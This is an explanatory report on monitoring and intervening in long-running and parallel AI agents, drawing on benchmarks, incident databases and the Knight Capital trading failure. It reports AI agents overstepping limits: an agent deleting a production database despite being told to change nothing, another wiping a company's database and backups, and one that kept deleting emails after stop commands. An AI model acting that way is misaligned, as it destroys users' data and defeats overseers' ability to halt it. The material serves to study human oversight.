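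### Tasks that wait for days

A task that watches for news may rightly do nothing for hours, so an outside observer cannot easily tell whether it is still working properly. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight such tasks, which lasted from two weeks to two months on a simulated clock. The agents received real news, prices, company filings and social media posts from 2026 in their original order.

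Jin and colleagues compared three ways of waking an agent. The agent either chose how long to sleep, wrote a small program that watched for events and woke it, or followed a timetable it could add to. In one task, agents had to record companies' financial filings before the stock market next opened. GPT-5.6 luna recorded 10% of them correctly and on time when it chose how long to sleep, 61% with a timetable and 76% with a program that watched for events. No method was best on every task, and results varied widely between runs with the same model and method.

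Some agents stopped making progress without crashing. One, using Claude Haiku, delivered its daily summaries for a week, slept for three weeks, then tried to deliver the rest on the last day. Another, using Qwen, woke on schedule every time but did nothing. A check that only confirmed the agent was running would have shown the second agent as healthy throughout.

Checking duties one at a time would have exposed both. In another task, agents had to place a loss-limiting order within two hours of every trade, and the test checked each duty once, at its deadline. In the thought experiment, the firm could similarly give the news task an hour to correct an article after a company corrects its figures. On days with no duties, the firm could compare the latest news item the task has read with the latest one in the feed.

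These tests probably make timing look easier than it is, because the simulated clock stands still while the model reasons.

### What the checks cost

Frequent checks use tokens and can interrupt useful work. On a short job, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Fourney and colleagues suspect that Magentic-One did relatively better on hard tasks because its overhead is worthwhile only when a task has many steps.

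A simple model shows how often to check. Suppose a review costs $c$ minutes of work, and tasks get stuck at an average rate $\lambda$ per minute. If reviews come every $\tau$ minutes, a stuck task wastes about $\tau/2$ minutes before anyone notices. The loss per minute of work is

$$\frac{c}{\tau}+\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

This loss is smallest when $\tau=\sqrt{2c/\lambda}$. If a review takes one minute and a task gets stuck about once every 50 minutes, the best interval is ten minutes, with a loss of 20%. Reviews every two minutes would lose 52%, and reviews every 40 minutes about 43%. If a program can do the review in three seconds, the best interval falls to about two minutes and the loss to 4.5%. The model assumes that every review is right, but a false alarm that restarts a healthy agent can waste far more time than the review takes.

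Ordinary software can do many of these checks, such as comparing a time limit with the time left, looking for missing files or running tests, without using any tokens. It can also run the checks on a saved copy, so the agent doesn't have to stop and a half-finished edit doesn't count as a failure.

The costs in ReLiveGym suggest how much could be saved, although they are for doing the tasks, not for checking progress. GPT-5.6 terra produced perfect daily summaries with all three methods, but spent $0.27 with a watching program, $4.38 when it chose its own sleep and $5.73 with a timetable. Watching programs can be less accurate, however. When GPT-5.6 luna had to report prices every hour, its watching programs cost about a cent per run but got only 74% of the reports right on average. With a timetable, it spent $6.96 and got 99% right.

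Waking an agent more often can also make its decisions worse. In a forecasting task, agents that woke on a schedule did so most often and kept moving their predictions closer to certainty, which made the predictions overconfident. A progress check should therefore test the work without prompting the agent to reconsider every decision.

Reviewing agents' progress partway through a task is sometimes worth the cost. On a task where agents had to predict which social media posts would become popular, Jin and colleagues started three agents at once and dropped weaker ones on days 2 and 7, based on their results so far. This raised the average score in all six combinations of model and waking method they tested, but cost 1.61 times as much on average. The approach didn't consistently help on a task where agents had to warn of sudden price moves, because a poor start mattered less.

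Nobody has tested how much regular reviews would improve parallel coding agents. Li and colleagues attribute only 25 of the 804 instances directly to a main agent that failed to monitor progress, but they also count 128 in which a sub-agent stopped before it had finished. This happened in the seqtk run, where comparing two time limits would have been enough to predict the problem.

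## When and how to intervene

Predicting that the seqtk run would fail could have saved it only if somebody had acted on the prediction. An intervention is any outside step that delays, changes, stops or reverses an agent's actions. When several tasks run at once, intervening in one also affects the others, so stopping the right task can still do harm.

### Five points at which to act

| Intervention | When it acts | What can happen to the other tasks |
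|---|---|---|
| Limit | Before the run | They may share an allowance that one task uses up |
| Approval | Before a single action | They carry on, so the facts can change while the request waits |
| Pause or redirection | During the run | They wait for the paused task's results or locks |
| Emergency stop | Once harm has begun | They lose whatever the stopped task was supplying |
| Repair | After the harm | They may already have acted on what the repair changes |

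A limit can cap spending, block a tool or forbid deletion. It works instantly and needs nobody's attention, but only if something other than the model enforces it. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing, and it deleted his production database anyway. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures between people and agents, includes this case and points out that an agent treats a ban in its prompt as one more request to weigh against others. Limits can also backfire. If the trading task in the thought experiment has a daily cap on all its orders, it may use up the allowance on purchases and then be unable to sell. The cap should leave room for orders that reduce the firm's holdings.

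Approval is most useful just before an action that nobody can reverse. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. An approval request would have prevented this. But in a parallel run, the other tasks keep working while a person reads the request, so the situation may change before the person answers. An approval should therefore expire after a short time or depend on a condition, such as a maximum price. The person also needs to see what the other tasks are about to do, because actions that look harmless alone can cause harm together, as with the article and the share purchase.

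A paused task keeps its locks and leaves its orders on the exchange, so pausing may not be gentler than stopping. When the task resumes, its information dates from before the pause. Redirection often fails too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who found that giving an agent the right information midway didn't get it back on track. The developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

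An emergency stop ends the task. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. Not every agent counts as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that a safe state always exists once an agent has done something irreversible. With parallel tasks, a state can also be safe for one task and unsafe for another. For example, if the firm stops a task that was about to add a disclosure to a published article, the article stays online without the disclosure.

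Repair usually means compensating for the original action with a new one, which other tasks may misinterpret. If the news task retracts an article and the share price drops, the trading task may treat the lower price as a bargain. The firm should either inform the other tasks before the repair or pause them until it is finished.

### Stopping the trader, the publisher or both

Suppose the news task has published the article that omits the warehouse sale. The share price has risen from $20.00 to $20.60, and the trading task has bought 500 shares and placed an order for 500 more. Someone at the firm now discovers the mistake.

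| The firm stops | What continues | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trading task | The news task may publish more about a company in which the firm owns shares | 500 shares that no task is watching, and an order that the exchange can still carry out |
| Only the news task | The trading task keeps buying as the price rises | A wrong article, with no task left to correct it |
| Both | Readers keep buying because of the article | The article, the shares and the order |

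None of these stops is enough. A better response would take several steps:

1. Block new purchases, cancel the open order and wait for the exchange to confirm.
2. Allow the news task to work only on a correction, which a person checks against the company's report.
3. Publish the correction, including the fact that the firm owns shares.
4. Decide what to do with the shares once readers have had time to react.

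If the correction comes before the sale and the price returns to $20.00, the firm loses $300 on its 500 shares. It could avoid the loss by selling first, but the buyers might be people misled by an article that the firm knew was wrong. That would be unfair to them and possibly illegal. An automatic stop that sells everything immediately would have the same problem, even though it looks like the safest option because it leaves the firm with no open position.

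### Errors that agents correct themselves

Intervening early can prevent more harm, but it can also break good work or interrupt an agent that was about to fix its own mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents correct their own errors, using 1,259 records of agents working in web browsers and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. An error counted as self-corrected if the agent resolved it without outside help before the record ended.

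| Tasks | Model | Errors | Self-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and desktop programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 45.6% |
| Browser and desktop programs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Browser and desktop programs | Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Websites | GPT-5 | 201 | 32.8% |

Overall, the agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors. The median correction took two steps on the browser and desktop tasks and three on the website tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Waiting a few steps would therefore have made many interventions unnecessary.

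However, correcting one error did not predict that the run would succeed. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they corrected some, about the same as when they corrected none (20.6%).

After correcting an error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first correction. Another explanation is that some types of error are easier to correct, so an agent that can fix one can usually fix the next.

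A simple rule shows how these rates affect the decision. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent corrects the error, $H$ the harm from waiting if it doesn't, and $B$ the value of the good work that an intervention would break. If interventions always succeed and self-corrected errors do no harm, intervening is better when

$$(1-p)H > B$$

Across all browser and desktop tasks, $p$ was 54.8%, so the harm would have to be at least 2.2 times the value of the broken work. For the website tasks, it would have to be 1.5 times. If a restart wastes $20 of work, the thresholds are about $44 and $30.

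When an action is irreversible, $p$ is zero for the harm it causes, so it is worth intervening whenever $H$ is larger than $B$. For example, an agent that sends an email to the wrong person may notice the mistake two steps later, but by then the recipient has the email. This is one reason reversibility is among Partnership on AI's criteria for monitoring.

Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. The program identified 64% of the errors that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never corrected. About 28% of its warnings were unnecessary because the agent did correct the error. Asking a language model to make the prediction identified 57%, with the same proportion of unnecessary warnings, so the program helped only a little with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It helped more with the other two agent models.

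In these tests, the program was given the moment of each error, which a real monitor would have to detect first. The researchers also didn't intervene, so it is unknown how many of the uncorrected errors an intervention would have fixed.

### One intervention before an irreversible action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) carried out interventions in a simulation of an online shop's back office, where agents running on small models handled refunds, product recalls and stock. A supervising model followed each run without knowing how it would end. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and couldn't send the agent any advice.

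Canale and Soulis scored each intervention as follows:

1. They restored the shop to its state just before the action.
2. They carried out the supervisor's replacement and let the same agent finish alone, five times.
3. They did the same with the agent's original action, also five times.
4. They subtracted the success rate in step 3 from that in step 2, then took off 5 points for the interruption.

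Step 3 is needed because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help, and the supervisor would otherwise get credit for that success.

The test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Rise in success rate on failing runs, in points | Interventions in the 25 good runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
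| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

A single well-placed action therefore rescued many runs. A small, openly available model from DeepSeek did about as well as any other supervisor, and the top two supervisors' results were too close to rank.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. Its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw a whole failed run and knew that it had failed, but by 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. In live runs, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, which didn't stop the agent from repeating its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, a firm that wants a live supervisor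 should test models on live runs rather than choose the one that best explains past failures.

Intervening also looked more attractive than it usually would, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. Suppose that only 2% of a firm's 1,000 runs would fail. A supervisor with DeepSeek's results would intervene in all 20 failing runs and in about 118 of the 980 good ones. If each interruption deducted 5 points, the gain of 870 points would still exceed the loss of about 690. If each deducted 10 points, the loss would be about 1,380, and the firm would do better without the supervisor.

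Unnecessary interventions did almost no damage in the simulated shop, since the agents usually completed the task anyway, but in a market, replacing a good order with a bad one loses money. Canale and Soulis also kept only failing runs from which the agent rarely recovered on its own, so the supervisors had few chances to interrupt an agent that was correcting itself. Duan and colleagues found such self-correction in about half of errors.

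The shop also did not change while the supervisor was reasoning, and no other task was running in it. DeepSeek's model produced an average of 8,660 tokens at each check. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, each refund would be delayed by almost a minute and a half on average. That is acceptable for a refund, but a share order approved after such a delay may be based on an outdated price.

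### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem when they wanted one person to operate several robots. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots a person can handle. Let $NT$ be the time a robot can work well without attention (its "neglect time") and $IT$ the attention it then needs (its "interaction time"). While one robot works alone, the person has time to attend to $NT/IT$ others, so the total is

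$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an AI agent can work for ten minutes unattended and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The person spends two minutes on each of the six agents in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

This only works if the agents need help at neatly spaced times. The times might instead vary at random around the same averages (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in simple models of queues). With six agents, the person would then already be busy when 72% of requests arrived, and requests would wait an average of 2.8 minutes. With three agents, the figures are 32% and 45 seconds.

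A later version of fan-out, by Mary Cummings and colleagues, adds the waiting time $WT$ for people who control several drones:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With a wait of 2.8 minutes, the estimate falls from six to about three. Waiting time also includes any delay before the person notices that a drone needs help.

Shared errors are worse than random ones because several agents need attention at once. If a false news report misleads all six agents, the last one waits ten minutes, long enough in the earlier example for an error to go round a feedback loop five times. Fan-out is also calculated as if the agents were independent, but if the person stops the trading task, the news task may need attention too, even though nothing was wrong with it a minute earlier.

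Software developers spend most of their interaction time with agents on review. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. They rarely watched, and some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They talked much more about review in the interviews. One developer read and approved every line, and others said they had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something.

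If an agent works for 10 minutes and its code takes 20 minutes to review, the fan-out is 1.5, so one person can't keep two agents busy. Longer unattended runs don't necessarily help, because they usually produce more code to review. If both times double, the fan-out stays the same.

The developers saved time with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts raise the fan-out, the number of agents a person can attend to, but only because the developer checks less. Fan-out doesn't measure how well the person attends to them. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't time the work or report how many agents each developer ran, so their interviews can't be used to test the formula. The interviews do suggest that a person who starts dozens of coding agents will usually check only a small sample of what the agents do.

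### Interventions that came too late or didn't work

Real incidents show how supervision fails outside experiments. Wang and colleagues collected theirs from two public databases of reported AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database:

1. On 17 June 2026, the databases contained 3,754 records between them.
2. A search for 98 agent products, for the label "agentic" and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles found 979 records. Removing duplicates left 950.
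3. The researchers read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or harm that didn't arise between the agent and people.
4. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One incident could belong to several.

They also recorded whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent mostly acted on its own (high autonomy). Four of the 12 kinds concern intervention:

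| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no time to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 25 | 17 | 42 |
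| No effective repair: people can't undo the action or get it put right | 22 | 20 | 42 |

In one of the 54 high-autonomy cases with no time to intervene, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletion. No supervisor could have reacted in time, so only narrower permissions or a required approval before deletion would have helped.

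In another incident, a safety researcher at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting emails in her inbox. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A stop command should go directly to the program that runs the tools, because the agent may not act on a command sent through the same conversation as ordinary instructions.

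Actions the agent has already started may also continue after it is stopped. An Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping it wouldn't have called back the technicians who had already left.

As Wang and colleagues stress, their counts describe reported incidents and can't be used to estimate how common each failure is. Newspapers are more likely to report a deleted database than an agent that somebody stopped in time. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the categories seem more reliable than the counts.

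This study also defines "agent" broadly, to include voice assistants and chatbots. One of the 25 low-autonomy cases of failed intervention is a companion chatbot that continued its sexual advances after users rejected them. Such cases provide little evidence about how to stop an agent that trades shares.

### Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

Trading firms had to stop fast automated systems long before users of AI agents did. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the program was handling 212 small customer orders when it sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes. These orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 for each customer order.

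According to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers and nobody checked. The old code on that server had a feature to stop it from sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved this feature at some point and never tested it again.

Knight had a chance to prevent the accident. According to Advisor.ca's report on the SEC's findings, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened that mentioned the program and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

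Knight's first attempts to intervene made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the old fault appeared on those servers too. They had 45 minutes, far longer than the owners of the PocketOS database, but they misunderstood the problem. When the program stopped, Knight still held several billion dollars' worth of shares it didn't want. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

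In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under the market access rule the agency had adopted in 2010. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the rule requires brokers to have controls for mistaken and duplicate orders and for orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Such a limit can stop a program even if nobody understands the fault. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown evenly to, say, $4.5 billion over 45 minutes, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after one minute.

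EU rules also require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. It doesn't sell the shares they have already bought, so a firm still needs a plan for its open positions. The market agent's firm would also need a plan for its published articles.

Exchanges can also stop everyone at once. In the US, they halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. A halt gives people time to check a report or find more buyers, so it could help in the kind of AI-driven meltdown the Bank of England has warned about. But the thresholds are much too high to catch most errors. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 moved the index by only about 1%.

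Halting one market also doesn't necessarily calm another. During the flash crash of 2010, an exchange paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Stopping the trading task but not the news task could fail in a similar way.

Traders may also rush to sell because they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. Critics blamed traders' rush to sell before a halt, though Chinese shares were already under pressure for other reasons.

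### Should people stay in the loop if they can't keep up?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person has to judge what an agent is doing while it runs, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance. But they also argue that today's agents wear down the people who supervise them. Someone who approves one request after another gradually stops reading them carefully. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983, which she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

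Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Software handles the checks that need no judgment.
- Reviewers see related actions together instead of one at a time.
- The firm plants known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them.
- Reviewers take breaks and regularly do the underlying work themselves.
- Nobody approves actions from which they benefit.

Reviewing related actions together would suit parallel tasks particularly well, because the same person would see both the article and the share purchase. The planted errors would show how reliably reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer misses four out of ten, the firm shouldn't count on approvals to stop bad trades. However, these measures are mostly proposals, and some of the evidence that reviewers' attention declines comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Researchers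 don't yet know how quickly attention declines in people who supervise agents.

Better explanations and records may not be enough to let people keep up. Mitchell and colleagues say that these help, but that explanations can be wrong and people often accept them without much thought. Knight's 97 emails support this view, since the staff already had the information they needed.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents may act too fast for human supervisors, especially when several interact. Automatic stops are faster, but the researchers caution that somebody has to specify the triggers in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. This is a serious problem for narrow triggers, such as a list of forbidden sentences. It matters less for broad ones, such as a maximum loss or a maximum number of orders per minute, which can catch faults that nobody foresaw. However, these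 numeric limits would not catch errors of content, such as an article that overlooks a warehouse sale.

A sensible arrangement for the market agent would be to let software stop the trading task but require a person to restart it. Stopping may have to happen within seconds, and an unnecessary stop usually means only a few missed trades, provided the task isn't in the middle of reducing a risky position. Restarting can wait until someone has looked at both tasks, corrected the article and decided what to do with the shares. The firm would also have to rehearse this on quiet days, because Knight's staff had to diagnose their program for the first time while it was losing about $10 million a minute.
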